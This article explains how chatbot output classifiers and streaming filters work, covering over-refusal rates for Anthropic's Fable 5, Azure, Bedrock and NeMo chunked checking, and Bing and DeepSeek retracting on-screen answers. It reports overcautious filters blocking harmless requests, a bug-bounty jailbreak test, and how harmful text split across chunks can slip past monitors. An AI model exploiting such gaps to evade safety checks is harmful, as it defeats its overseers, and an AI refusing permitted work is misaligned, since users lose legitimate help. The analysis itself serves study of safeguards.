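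The older design refused 1.74% of traffic in one paper and 0.073% in the next, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than the probe. Different thresholds are a likely cause. Sharma and colleagues allowed up to 5% false positives on single-turn questions from WildChat, while Cunningham and colleagues aimed for a refusal rate of 0.1%. The training data and the underlying models had also changed.

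A refusal or a flag on live traffic isn't necessarily a mistake, though both papers sometimes call such figures false-positive rates. If the January system flags 5 exchanges out of 10,000, they could all come from novelists and chemistry students, or from people who want a weapon. Cunningham and colleagues don't separate correct flags from mistaken ones.

An average over all traffic can also hide a high rate for a few people. Most conversations are about things like emails, homework and code, and are very unlikely to set off a weapons filter. Suppose one exchange in 1,000 involves poisons, explosives or dangerous germs, and all the flags come from those exchanges. An overall rate of 0.05% would then mean that the filter flags half of them. The real concentration is probably less extreme, but Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than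 elsewhere. A crime writer therefore can't assume from the 0.05% average that only one of their requests in 2,000 will be flagged.

### A much broader filter for Claude Fable 5

All of these rates come from weapons filters. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model far more capable than any it had offered the public before. Its classifiers covered much more, and Anthropic's launch post lists three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a rival. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

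Fable's filters probably work much like the January system. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* (2026) uses the two classifier papers to explain them and says Anthropic introduced the upgraded system earlier that year. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes the same arrangement of a probe and a second classifier for Claude Opus 5. But Fable's rules and thresholds are different, so the 0.05% figure can't be applied to it.

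*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) told developers that the launch safeguards were tuned for robustness first and that harmless technical work would sometimes trigger them. According to the launch post, the biology filter was broad because blocking a short list of questions about bioweapons no longer seemed enough. The models had become better at real laboratory problems, and Anthropic worried about well-resourced groups using them for risky research.

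Harmful and useful biology can also look alike. In August, Anthropic gave the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the germ the vaccine protects against. Scientists isolated parts of a snake venom to develop the blood-pressure drug captopril. It is a mistake for a classifier to block such work, but allowing everything that resembles it could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic accepted these mistakes at first, and said that waiting for a better filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

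Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". On the scale used earlier for the four invented passages, this is like setting the threshold at 0.3 to be sure of catching the recipe at 0.91, and accepting that the overdose and the knife fight will be blocked too. For Fable, Anthropic made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch.

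This makes the term "false positive" ambiguous. In its June and August posts, Anthropic used it for harmless requests that fall inside the margin. In its September post about the successor model, Fable 5.1, it defined false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block". Read strictly, that definition excludes everything the company deliberately blocks as a precaution. The definition makes no difference to a user whose scene is blocked because it falls inside the margin, but it matters for any claim that false positives have fallen.

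### The complaints and the figures

A day after the launch, Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that customers were complaining about refusals to answer harmless questions. Even the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Fortune, 2026).

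The figure of 0.05% of queries applies to the January system on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claburn quotes Anthropic as saying that Fable's safeguards trigger in "less than five percent of sessions". Early data in the launch post match this, with more than 95% of Fable sessions involving no fallback. The two figures differ by a factor of about 100, but they don't conflict, because the first describes the January system and the second describes Fable at launch.

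The two figures also use different units, since one counts requests and the other counts sessions. A session can contain many requests, and a single flag is enough for the whole session to count as flagged. If each request had an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, about 4.9% of sessions with 100 requests would contain at least one, so even a single filter could produce figures this far apart. Converting the session figure to a rate per request would require knowing how many requests a typical Fable session contained. The session figure, like the 0.05%, also includes correct flags.

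Outside testers got much higher rates because their questions are harder and more scientific than most people's. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on roughly 8% of its tasks, most of them science questions. The rate was about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

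These tests weren't designed to measure false alarms, and Anthropic may have meant to block some of the questions. But they show that an average block rate is a poor guide to how often a particular user will be blocked. The same filter didn't affect 95% of sessions, yet it blocked almost everything in two subjects. It might have frequently interrupted someone writing a novel about a virologist, though it would probably never have interrupted someone writing a family saga.

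### Changes since June

Anthropic first made the filters stricter. On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. The controls followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier to block this workaround. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging more often.

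*Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5*, an article from it-daily, collects complaints made after the relaunch. In one case, Fable switched to the older model when asked to find unused lines in a program. Developers also suspected that words such as "security", "unsafe" and "hook" set off the filter. Programmers often use all three, and "unsafe" is a keyword in Rust. These are users' guesses about what triggered the filter, many of them from Reddit, but they are consistent with Anthropic's warning.

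Another change in June had a similar drawback. Anthropic decided to make a hidden safeguard for AI research visible to users, and said that keeping it robust would mean more false positives for a while. In the same statement, Anthropic promised that its biology and cybersecurity classifiers would trigger less often on harmless requests.

In August, Anthropic improved its biology classifier. It rewrote the classifier's constitution, the list of restricted and permitted content, to describe permitted uses in much more detail. After asking experts inside and outside the company for comments, it generated new training data from the revised list and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research (work with both beneficial and harmful applications). Raising the threshold would have been quicker, but it would also have let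 more dangerous requests through. Retraining can stop the classifier from blocking harmless requests while it continues to block dangerous ones.

In Anthropic's own tests, this change reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. No outside group has confirmed that figure, and because it counts all biology fallbacks, it doesn't show how many of the remaining ones are mistakes. It also doesn't cover cybersecurity, so the change doesn't help someone writing a hacking thriller.

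Anthropic expects the biggest difference for everyday health questions and schoolwork, such as reading lab results or understanding symptoms. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, now Claude Opus 5. Fable will therefore probably handle a scene in which a nurse explains a blood test, but one in which a poisoner compares toxins may well go to the other model, especially if the writer wants accurate details.

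Anthropic added the new classifier to Claude's own apps and developer platform on 6 August, with cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock to follow. So for a time, the same request could be treated differently depending on where a person used the model.

Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic says 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. The comparison with launch favors 5.1, because Fable 5 had already improved by September, and it doesn't show whether 5.1 does any better than Fable 5 after the August update. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity in 5.1 because the model is more capable in that area.

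Anthropic's help page for the two Fable models still calls the safeguards "intentionally broad". It adds a fourth area, a narrow set of tasks in building large AI models. The page says that, as of September 2026, false-positive rates were lowest for biology, distillation and AI development, which implies that cybersecurity had the highest. It tells users to expect high fallback rates for cybersecurity, even though the model can help with routine security tasks. It gives no rate for any of the four areas.

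On Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, the decision to block may depend on the user's account as well as the text. Anthropic says its efforts to block fewer legitimate requests on these models include "factoring in a range of account trust signals". If these signals affect blocking, the same chapter could go through for one writer and trigger a fallback for another.

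## Holding text back or checking it while it is shown

A classifier takes a moment to check text, and the model keeps writing in the meantime. A service that streams its answers can hold each piece of text until the classifier has cleared it, which makes the reader wait. Or it can show the text while the classifier checks it, but then the reader may see text that the service later cuts off or removes.

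Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second, the service checks the answer in pieces of 200 tokens (about 150 words), and each check takes 0.3 seconds. The model finishes the first piece after 4 seconds, and the verdict arrives at 4.3 seconds. If the service holds the text, the reader sees an empty screen until then. If it shows the text as the model writes it, the first word appears almost immediately, but 215 tokens are on the screen when the verdict arrives, including 15 written during the check.

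For pieces of n tokens, a writing speed of r tokens a second and a verdict time of v seconds:

delay before the first text, if held = n / r + v

tokens on screen before the first verdict, if shown = n + r × v

The second result is just the first multiplied by r. In both cases the model writes for 4.3 seconds without a verdict, and the reader either waits or reads unchecked text. Smaller pieces reduce both numbers but require more checks, as these figures for a scene of 1,000 tokens show:

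| Piece size | First text, if held | On screen before the first verdict, if shown | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 1.3 seconds | 65 tokens | 20 |
| 200 tokens | 4.3 seconds | 215 tokens | 5 |
| The whole scene | 20.3 seconds | 1,000 tokens | 1 |

Readers notice the delay from holding text back mostly at the start. If the model keeps writing during the checks, the 200-token pieces arrive at 4.3, 8.3, 12.3, 16.3 and 20.3 seconds, so the last one is only 0.3 seconds late. Most people need more than half a minute to read a piece of about 150 words, so the next one arrives long before they need it. Someone who asks for a whole chapter would probably stop noticing the delay after the first few seconds, but someone in a roleplay with short turns has to wait again for every reply.

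The choice also affects where the answer breaks off. When text is held back for checking, the reader never sees the flagged piece, so the trigger comes after the last visible word. With parallel checking, the trigger is usually on the screen already. If it is in the first sentence of a piece, nearly 200 tokens of harmless prose can follow before the halt. The collar scene in AI Studio vanished at about "He is free", but if Google checks in parallel, the trigger could have been something earlier, such as the explosive collar.

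### The streaming filters in Azure, Bedrock and NeMo

Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA each offer developers a filter that can either hold text back until it is checked or check it while it is shown. Azure OpenAI is Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models. Amazon Bedrock is a similar service with models from several companies, and its filter is called Guardrails. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit that developers add to their own apps. The table is based on Microsoft's *Content streaming*, AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* and NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*.

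| Filter and mode | Piece size | Earlier text reread | What the app gets after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, default (holds) | No figure given | No figure given | An error in place of the piece |
| Azure, asynchronous (shows first) | No pieces; a flag comes within about 1,000 characters | No figure given | A late signal, then the stream ends |
| Bedrock, synchronous (holds; default) | No figure given | No figure given | The filter acts before the piece goes out |
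| Bedrock, asynchronous (shows first) | No figure given | No figure given | No further pieces |
| NeMo, checking first (holds) | 200 tokens | 50 tokens | An error, then the stream ends |
| NeMo, sending first | 200 tokens | 50 tokens | The same error, after the text |

Azure's asynchronous filter sends some messages that contain new text to display and others that contain only the filter's findings on text the app already has, identified by character positions. In one of Microsoft's samples, the first findings cover characters 44 to 198 and later ones cover 44 to 571. The filter therefore seems to have rechecked that short answer from the start, but Microsoft doesn't present this as a rule.

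A thousand characters are roughly 170 words, which take about five seconds to generate at 50 tokens a second. So the reader can see about as much flagged text as in the timing example, even though the asynchronous filter doesn't divide the text into fixed pieces.

A filter can stop an answer that contains nothing dangerous, such as song lyrics. In Microsoft's example of a blocked answer, the user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and the model begins to supply them. Nearly 1,000 characters are then rated safe for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. In the next message, the filter reports protected text, and the stream ends. A novelist whose character sings a whole song could presumably trigger the same check.

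Azure doesn't erase text from the reader's screen, so Microsoft tells developers to build the removal into their apps, and recommends the default mode for apps that can't take text back. It lists "creative writing assistants" among the suitable uses for the asynchronous filter, which shows text first. A fiction writer using such an assistant may therefore see a paragraph disappear if the developer built in the removal, or see the story stop with the paragraph still on screen if the developer didn't.

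Microsoft now offers the asynchronous filter to all customers. In the October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering*, it was still a preview for customers whom Microsoft had approved to change their filters.

Developers notice when Azure holds text back. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for developers, describes Azure's streaming as slow and "in big chunks", and reports that some users fixed this by switching to the asynchronous filter. In the forum thread *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, a developer who made the same change wrote that the model "started responding in lightning speed". These are individual reports, but they fit Microsoft's description of the two modes.

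The help page also suggests smoothing the text inside the app, so that a large piece appears gradually. This makes it harder to tell from the screen whether a service holds text back or checks it while it is shown, because words that appear one at a time may come from a piece that the filter cleared several seconds earlier.

Bedrock's two modes are similar to Azure's, but AWS publishes less about them. In asynchronous mode, AWS promises only that the filter will block later pieces of text once it detects a problem. AWS doesn't describe a way to retract earlier pieces, so removing them must be up to the app. Asynchronous mode also can't mask sensitive information, such as by replacing a phone number with a placeholder, though masking is of little use once the number is on the screen.

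In Bedrock Agents, AWS's service for building assistants that carry out tasks, the filter runs every 50 characters by default, or about every eight or nine words, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*. A developer can choose a larger interval, and then the answer arrives in larger pieces with fewer checks. This setting doesn't necessarily apply to an app that calls a model directly.

NVIDIA's NeMo calls its checks on answers "output rails". By default, the first check covers tokens 1 to 200, and the second covers tokens 151 to 400, rereading the last 50 tokens from the first. For speed, NVIDIA suggests checking pieces of 50 tokens with 20 reread. For safety, it suggests pieces of 300 tokens with 75 reread, and holding each piece back until it passes.

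Unless a developer turns on streaming, NeMo checks the complete answer before sending any of it. With streaming on, NeMo sends text before checking it by default, while Azure and Bedrock hold text by default. NeMo's error message includes the name of the check that blocked the text. NVIDIA's blog post *Stream Smarter and Safer* warns that the objectionable words may already have reached the user and makes the calling app responsible for dealing with them.

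NVIDIA's blog post and documentation describe the send-first mode differently. In the blog post, each token goes to the user as soon as the model has written it, as in the timing example. In the documentation, NeMo collects 200 tokens, sends them, and then runs the check. In that case, the reader would still wait 4 seconds for the first words, and sending first would save only the 0.3 seconds the check takes. The documentation is probably right, because it recommends smaller pieces to get the first words to the reader sooner, and the size of the pieces wouldn't affect that wait if every token went out immediately.

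### When a piece loses its surroundings

Checking in pieces can change what a sentence appears to mean. Suppose one piece of a novel ends with "Viktor leaned across the table and lowered his voice." The next begins:

"If you talk to the police, I'll burn your house down with you inside."

The second piece opens with a threat against an unnamed "you", and nothing in that line shows that Viktor is speaking or that he is a character. Later sentences may make this clear to a filter that judges the piece alone, but a piece of only 50 characters would end before the threat does.

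With NeMo's default settings, the filter also rereads the previous 50 tokens, or about 38 words. That is enough to include Viktor and the table, but probably not an explanation 300 words earlier that Viktor is an actor rehearsing for the village play.

Even with more context, the filter may block Viktor's line. The violence category in Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* includes weapons, bullying and intimidation, and a fictional threat can still count as intimidation. Developers using Azure can choose how severe content must be before the filter acts, so one app may allow the line while another blocks it. Context helps when the rules treat a character's threat differently from a real one and the filter has learned to tell them apart.

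Checking text in pieces can also miss harmful content, because a dangerous instruction split between two pieces may look harmless in each. NVIDIA recommends pieces of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context. It says pieces of 128 tokens reduce the delay but risk missing violations that cross a boundary.

The overlap between pieces is meant to catch such cases, but it also means the filter can block text the reader has already seen, even when the service holds text until it is checked. Suppose tokens 151 to 200 pass the first check and go to the reader. If the second check covers them again together with tokens 201 to 400 and blocks the combination, part of the blocked text is already on the screen. NVIDIA's documentation says that a user in this mode "never sees blocked content", which is true of the new tokens but not always of the rechecked ones.

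Rereading can also cause false alarms. At NeMo's default settings, the filter checks about a quarter of a long answer twice, with different surrounding text each time. A knife fight that passes at the end of one check could still be flagged at the start of the next. NVIDIA reports no measurements of how often this happens. The extra context should also prevent some false alarms, so rereading could increase or reduce the total number.

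Giving the filter more context takes more computing time. With NeMo's default settings, the filter processes 1,200 tokens to check a 1,000-token scene, 200 in the first check and 250 in each of the four later ones. If every check went back to the beginning, the filter would process 200 + 400 + 600 + 800 + 1,000 = 3,000 tokens. Checking more text at once may also delay each verdict. If the verdict time in the earlier example rose from 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, holding text back would delay the first text by 4.6 seconds, and parallel checking could leave 230 tokens on the screen.

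Rechecking a chapter as it grows costs much more than checking each part once. AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* explains that AWS measures use of its filter in units of 1,000 characters, multiplied by the number of safeguards, such as separate checks for violence and personal data. A chapter of 4,000 words has about 24,000 characters, so checking it once with three safeguards uses 72 units. Suppose a developer instead submits the whole chapter so far after every 1,000 characters, to give the filter the earlier context. One safeguard then uses 1 + 2 + 3 + … + 24 = 300 units, and three use 900.

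This is an extreme design, and developers have alternatives that need less computation. For instance, they could add a short summary of the story to each piece, though a summary might leave out the detail that makes a scene harmless. Anthropic's token-by-token classifiers avoid much of the repeated work by keeping intermediate results from earlier text. A filter that receives each piece as a separate request generally has to start again unless its developer has built in something similar.

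### From the verdict to the halt

Even when a classifier correctly flags an answer, the system still has to stop the text. In a bug-bounty test that Sharma and colleagues describe, participants looked for a single method that would make Claude answer ten forbidden questions about weapons. One report at first seemed to have found such a method, but the team traced the result to a deployment error, not to the classifier. The error let up to 128 more tokens through after a flag.

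At 50 tokens a second, 128 tokens take about 2.6 seconds to write. The classifier had flagged the text, but the rest of the system kept delivering text. The paper doesn't describe the error in detail, but a similar one could occur in the steps that follow a flag. The service has to signal the server running the model to stop, and it has to discard any tokens the model has written but the server hasn't sent. Words already sent will still reach the app, and some consumer chat apps then remove the whole answer.

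The error also affects the team's finding that 1.17% of jailbreak attempts would have revealed harmful information before the classifier reacted. That figure assumes that the answer stopped at the exact token where the score crossed the threshold. A lag of up to 128 tokens, or about 95 words, would probably have raised it, because an answer that is about to turn harmful can reveal a lot in that many words.

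A service that holds text back is less exposed to this kind of mistake. Its server releases each piece only after the classifier has cleared it, so a late order to stop wastes some computing power but doesn't show the reader any extra text. With parallel checking, the server keeps sending text until the order arrives, so the reader sees more if it is late or lost.

Even a service that holds text back for checking must decide what to do when the filter returns no result. If Azure's filter is down or can't finish in time, Microsoft completes the request without filtering and includes an error message that the app can check for. So if a writer's scene is blocked one day and goes through the next, the writer may think a small change of wording helped, when in fact the filter didn't run.

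## Chat interfaces that remove an answer already on screen

Several consumer chat apps have taken back answers that were already on the screen, usually by putting a stock sentence in their place.

### How a retraction works

DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released the R1 model in January 2025, has described its own system in unusual detail. The company runs R1 in an app and on a website, and anyone can also download the model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper about it, explains the checks on the official service. Suppose a user asks for a scene in which Marta poisons the man who killed her brother:

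1. R1 writes the scene and the app displays it.
2. After the exchange, the system compares the user's request with a list of keywords. "Poisons" could well be on it.
3. If a keyword matches, the system pastes the request and the scene into a prepared prompt and sends it to another model, DeepSeek-V3.
4. V3 writes an analysis of the scene, followed by the number of every rule the scene breaks, or −1 if it breaks none.
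5. The system uses this result to decide whether to retract the exchange. If it does, the app replaces the scene with a stock sentence.

The paper describes the steps from the keyword match to the decision and uses the word "retracted". People who watched the app reported what the reader sees at the start and at the end.

The keyword list is a crude first check, a bit like the probe in Anthropic's January system, and can't remove anything by itself. V3 then has to write its analysis before it gives a verdict. At 50 tokens a second, a 100-token analysis takes two seconds, plus the time V3 needs to read the scene. A finished answer can therefore stay on the screen for a few seconds before it disappears.

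V3's prompt lists eleven rules. Some cover dangerous content, such as advice on making weapons or drugs. Others forbid swearing, harsh mockery and "violent, pornographic, terrorist, or other negative content". The list makes no exception for fiction. Under the first rule, V3 must watch for role-play that coaxes a model into unsafe answers, and a disclaimer doesn't excuse those answers. Read literally, the rules would exclude most crime novels, though V3 may well be more lenient in practice.

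### Warnings and ended conversations

A service can attach a warning to a flagged answer and leave the text readable instead of removing it. ChatGPT used to do this with orange boxes, which sometimes appeared on the user's own prompts. OpenAI dropped the boxes in February 2025, according to The Roznama's *OpenAI strips warnings from ChatGPT, but its content policy hasnt changed* (2025). The content policy stayed the same, so the end of the warnings doesn't show that OpenAI checked any less.

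A service can also end the conversation. The earlier text may stay on the screen, but a novelist can't ask for the next chapter in that conversation. A warning, by contrast, removes no text, and a retraction removes one scene but lets the novelist continue.

These responses can occur together. Some users of Microsoft's Bing Chat reported that it erased an answer and then closed the conversation as well.

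### Bing Chat in February 2023

Microsoft opened Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its search engine, to a limited group of testers in February 2023. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, asked it how it would take revenge on a student who had tweeted about its confidential rules. Bing wrote several paragraphs of ideas, but they disappeared before Thompson could take a screenshot, and the message "I am sorry, I don't know how to discuss this topic" appeared in their place.

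Thompson asked for the text back. Bing replied that it couldn't repeat the answer it had just erased, because the answer had broken its rules. This reply is poor evidence that the model itself removed the text, because Thompson had already said in his request that Bing had erased something, and language models often go along with the assumptions in a question. Later that day Thompson recorded his screen, and he reports that Bing erased another answer after about 50 lines.

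The journalist Kevin Roose had a similar experience in a long conversation with Bing. When he asked about its "shadow self", it wrote that it would hack banks and nuclear plants, and the words quickly disappeared. BigDATAwire (2023), a trade publication, counts two such deletions in the conversation and attributes them to an apparent "safety override". The British broadcaster LBC reports that Bing replaced one of them with "Sorry, I don't have enough knowledge to talk about this".

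This has also happened with fiction, according to a forum commenter who asked Bing for a short story. About halfway through, several hundred words disappeared and Bing replied that it didn't want to talk about the topic any more. The commenter hadn't been reading along, so couldn't tell what had triggered the deletion, and couldn't reproduce it.

Another commenter in the same discussion had seen Bing's answers disappear many times. One disappeared while the commenter was researching how scientists had described the behaviour of pithed frogs (frogs whose brains the experimenters had destroyed). Bing was writing a paragraph about unconscious intentions, as far as the commenter could remember. The commenter concluded that a separate program was reading Bing's output with a delay and could remove it at any point.

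That is an inference from behaviour, but probably correct. If the model itself had been refusing, it would more likely have declined at the start or changed direction in its own words. Instead it wrote at length, and then a short stock message replaced the whole text.

Microsoft's reason for deleting these answers is less clear. As reported, they contained threats and fantasies but nothing a reader could use to hack a bank. Concern for its reputation seems to explain the deletions better than physical danger does, because a chatbot that plots revenge on a named student embarrasses the company that runs it. But the threats could also have frightened the student, and preventing that is a safety aim.

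Microsoft said publicly that long chats confused the model. The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023) reports that by 18 February the company had limited users to five messages per session and 50 a day. Microsoft said that most people sent fewer than five messages per session and that about 1% of users had chats of more than 50 messages. Someone writing a novel with Bing would have been in that 1%, and the new limit harmed them more than the deletions did.

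Microsoft also programmed the app to end the chat when users asked about Bing's feelings, according to *Sydney (Microsoft)*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki. It also changed the model's instructions so that Bing was supposed to end a conversation when it disagreed with the user. A user would have had trouble telling whether the app had closed the chat or the model had initiated the ending.

### DeepSeek's app in January 2025

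DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's download chart in January 2025, and reporters started asking it about Chinese politics. *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* (Meyer, 2025) describes asking R1 about the significance of Tiananmen Square, where Chinese troops killed pro-democracy protesters in 1989. R1 began to write about the massacre, but the app then deleted the text and replaced it with "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." A question about the Uyghur minority in Xinjiang produced whole paragraphs on human rights violations, followed by the same message.

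Others saw the same thing. Radio Free Asia's *How does DeepSeek answer sensitive questions about China?* (2025) reports that the chatbot refused some questions outright and erased its replies to others. Futurism's *I'm Sorry Dave* describes a Reddit user's screen recording in which the text disappears. With this many independent reports, there is little doubt that this happens.

The timing varied, though. Ars Technica's *The questions the Chinese government doesn't want DeepSeek AI to answer* describes an answer that disappeared as soon as R1 had finished it, which fits the check in DeepSeek's paper that runs after each exchange. But in PetaPixel's *DeepSeek AI Refuses to Answer Questions About Tiananmen Square 'Tank Man' Photo* (2025), the interruption came in the middle of a sentence. Asked about a famous picture of a man with grocery bags in front of tanks, R1 correctly named the photograph,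 gave the date, and had got as far as "during the Tiananmen" when the message appeared.

A check that runs only after the exchange ends can't do that, so DeepSeek must have had another check running while R1 wrote, perhaps a simple search for forbidden words in the output. Ars Technica also saw the error message interrupt R1 during its reasoning, the text it shows before an answer. The paper's safety section uses test results from April 2025, so it may describe a later version of the system than the one these reporters used.

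The checks weren't consistent either. After R1's answer vanished, Ars Technica asked the same question in a new chat, and the full answer appeared and stayed. R1's wording changes from one attempt to the next, and V3's judgement may change too, so an answer to the same question can be removed on one attempt and left on screen on another.

The deletions on political topics were almost certainly meant to comply with Chinese law. One of V3's eleven rules is that answers should comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship* explains that the government can hold companies liable for illegal content whether or not they knew it was illegal, and that some forbidden topics can't appear on a public list. Companies therefore have good reason to remove too much. The link between this particular rule and these deletions is an inference, because the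 app never shows the user which rule applied. The same system also serves ordinary safety aims, since the other rules cover drugs, fraud, self-harm and so on.

Finding out where the order to remove an answer came from requires looking at the data travelling between the service and the browser, because a screen recording shows only that the text vanished. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) examined this traffic for several Chinese chatbots in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. Their slides, from the Censored Planet Lab, describe 80 questions put to five models in three languages, for 1,200 samples. The team extracted the answers from the traffic and compared interfaces. One slide shows the error "data_inspection_failed" appearing while an answer was in progress. That name points to a separate inspection step far more directly than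 anything a user can see on the screen.

### R1 without the app

Running the model without the app stops the deletions, as expected if the app deletes the text, but the model may still not answer.

Meyer tried a version of R1 on a MacBook. It answered the questions about Tiananmen and the Uyghurs and, unlike the online R1, gave information about President Xi Jinping. It wouldn't answer when asked whether Xi had done anything bad, but it answered the same question about Donald Trump.

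This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Meyer didn't run the full R1, which is too large for a laptop. Meyer used a much smaller model with eight billion parameters, one of several that DeepSeek made by training other companies' open models, Qwen and Llama, on R1's output. Its answers about Tiananmen may come from the original open model.

*R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in DeepSeek's R1, finds that the refusals on Chinese politics are also part of the model that DeepSeek distributes for local use, and persist when someone runs it privately. As far as its authors know, R1 was the first model to have this kind of censorship built in.

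R1's training makes it refuse some political questions, and DeepSeek's service removes some of the answers that R1 gives anyway. Reporters saw both in the same week. When Radio Free Asia asked the chatbot in English what had happened on 4 June 1989, the chatbot said it couldn't answer, without first showing an answer and then deleting it. The deleted answers are the clearest sign that the service filters R1's output separately, since R1 had already written them.

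### ChatGPT and other chatbots in 2026

OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* says that the company runs automated checks on what people type into ChatGPT, what they upload and what the model answers. The tools include an internal version of the moderation service OpenAI offers developers. The evidence for what a retraction looks like in ChatGPT comes from a user's report.

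In the forum post *Content may violate usage*, a ChatGPT user complains that the chatbot often writes an answer and then immediately deletes it, with a notice that the request may violate policy. The user's example is an email reminding people about a survey deadline, which seems unlikely to violate any policy. The user now takes quick screenshots to save the text. This is one person's account, and nobody outside OpenAI can check what triggered the removal.

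OpenAI's 2026 help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that ChatGPT may instead run an extra check before returning a response, which makes the answer take longer than usual. The response continues if the check finds it safe; otherwise, the user may never get it. The page also says that a notice about the check doesn't by itself mean OpenAI has found a violation.

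Holding text back makes sense for subjects where the danger lies in the information, because a provider gains very little by removing an answer after someone has read it.

OpenAI's *Why was my ChatGPT prompt blocked?* suggests that people who think a prompt was wrongly blocked read the usage policies or contact support. A writer whose scene was removed could presumably do the same, though neither step restores the scene.

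Microsoft has since renamed Bing Chat to Copilot and rebuilt it more than once, so the deletions of 2023 are no guide to what Copilot does now. The "Content blocked" notices appear in AI Studio, which is Google's site for developers, and the Gemini app may behave differently. One company's practices also reveal little about another's, so we can't infer from these cases how Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, treats a flagged reply.

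### Is it better to show first and remove later?

Speed is the obvious argument for retraction, because the reader can start at once.

The check can also be more accurate when it runs on a finished answer, as it was for the full-text detectors that Li and colleagues tested. The full text includes details that may only appear at the end, such as that the white powder was aspirin.

But wrongly removing a finished answer loses more text than wrongly halting an unfinished one. Suppose, using invented error rates, that each scene is 2,000 words long. If a monitor wrongly halts 4% of scenes, on average halfway through, the writer loses an average of 40 words per scene. If a check on the finished text wrongly removes 1% of scenes, the writer loses all 2,000 words each time, or an average of 20 words per scene. When halts come halfway through on average, the later check loses fewer words as long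 as its false-alarm rate is less than half the monitor's. The writer may still prefer the halt, because half a scene gives them something to continue from.

DeepSeek tested its system on 1,120 questions about risky subjects, half in Chinese and half in English. GPT-4o sorted R1's answers into unsafe, safe and rejected, where "rejected" means the user got only a refusal or a stock message. Here are the results without and with the system, with the safe share calculated by subtracting the published unsafe and rejected shares from 100%.

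| Type of question | Unsafe | Rejected | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 19.7% → 9.1% | 3.8% → 17.2% | 76.5% → 73.7% |
| Illegal behaviour | 28.9% → 6.6% | 8.6% → 39.1% | 62.5% → 54.3% |
| Harm to people | 32.5% → 13.0% | 6.0% → 29.0% | 61.5% → 58.0% |
| Ethics | 16.9% → 6.9% | 0.6% → 13.1% | 82.5% → 80.0% |
| All | 25.2% → 8.5% | 5.6% → 27.3% | 69.2% → 64.2% |

The system removed about two-thirds of the unsafe answers. It also removed safe answers to about 5% of all questions, or some 56 of the 1,120, so roughly a quarter of the extra rejections replaced an acceptable answer. Ordinary users ask far fewer risky questions, so they would lose a much smaller share of their answers.

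The problem with using these figures to argue for retraction is that they count only what is left at the end. If the app displays an answer for ten seconds and then removes it, the test counts that as a rejection, even though the user has had ten seconds to read it. The share of questions that put unsafe text on a user's screen may be much closer to 25.2% than to 8.5%.

Retraction works worst against the people it should stop. Someone who wants instructions for a poison can film the screen, as Thompson and the Reddit user did for other reasons, and keep the whole answer, while a novelist who doesn't expect the deletion loses the chapter. Retraction does more good when the reader never wanted the text, for example when a chatbot starts describing self-harm to someone who asked about something else. It also keeps the text from anyone who opens the conversation later, such as a child on a shared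 computer.

Removing answers has a poor record of protecting a company's reputation. The deleted answers from Bing and DeepSeek became news partly because the companies had deleted them. Removal may be more useful to a company that fears its regulator, since the company can at least show that it acted. A Chinese lawyer would have to say whether displaying an answer for a few seconds already breaks Chinese law.

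Bing's stock message, "I don't have enough knowledge", was untrue, since the model had just written several paragraphs on the subject. DeepSeek's "beyond my current scope" is no better. DeepSeek's system could give the actual reason, because V3 writes out an analysis and the number of the broken rule. A writer who learned that a scene had failed for swearing could decide whether the swearing mattered. DeepSeek may withhold the reason so that people can't use it to get around the rules, and naming a secret topic would defeat the purpose of keeping it secret, but neither concern applies to an email about a survey.

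The lost text is also hard to replace. A chatbot asked for the same scene again will write a different one, which may lack the line the writer liked. If a scene is merely violent or rude, a provider could hide it behind a warning and let an adult reader open it. This would add little risk, since the reader has already seen the text, and the writer would keep the chapter.

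## What happens to the text and the conversation after a halt

A halt leaves an unfinished chapter on the screen. Whether a model finishes it, and which model does, depends on the provider and on how the developer set up the app. Anthropic documents this process in detail.

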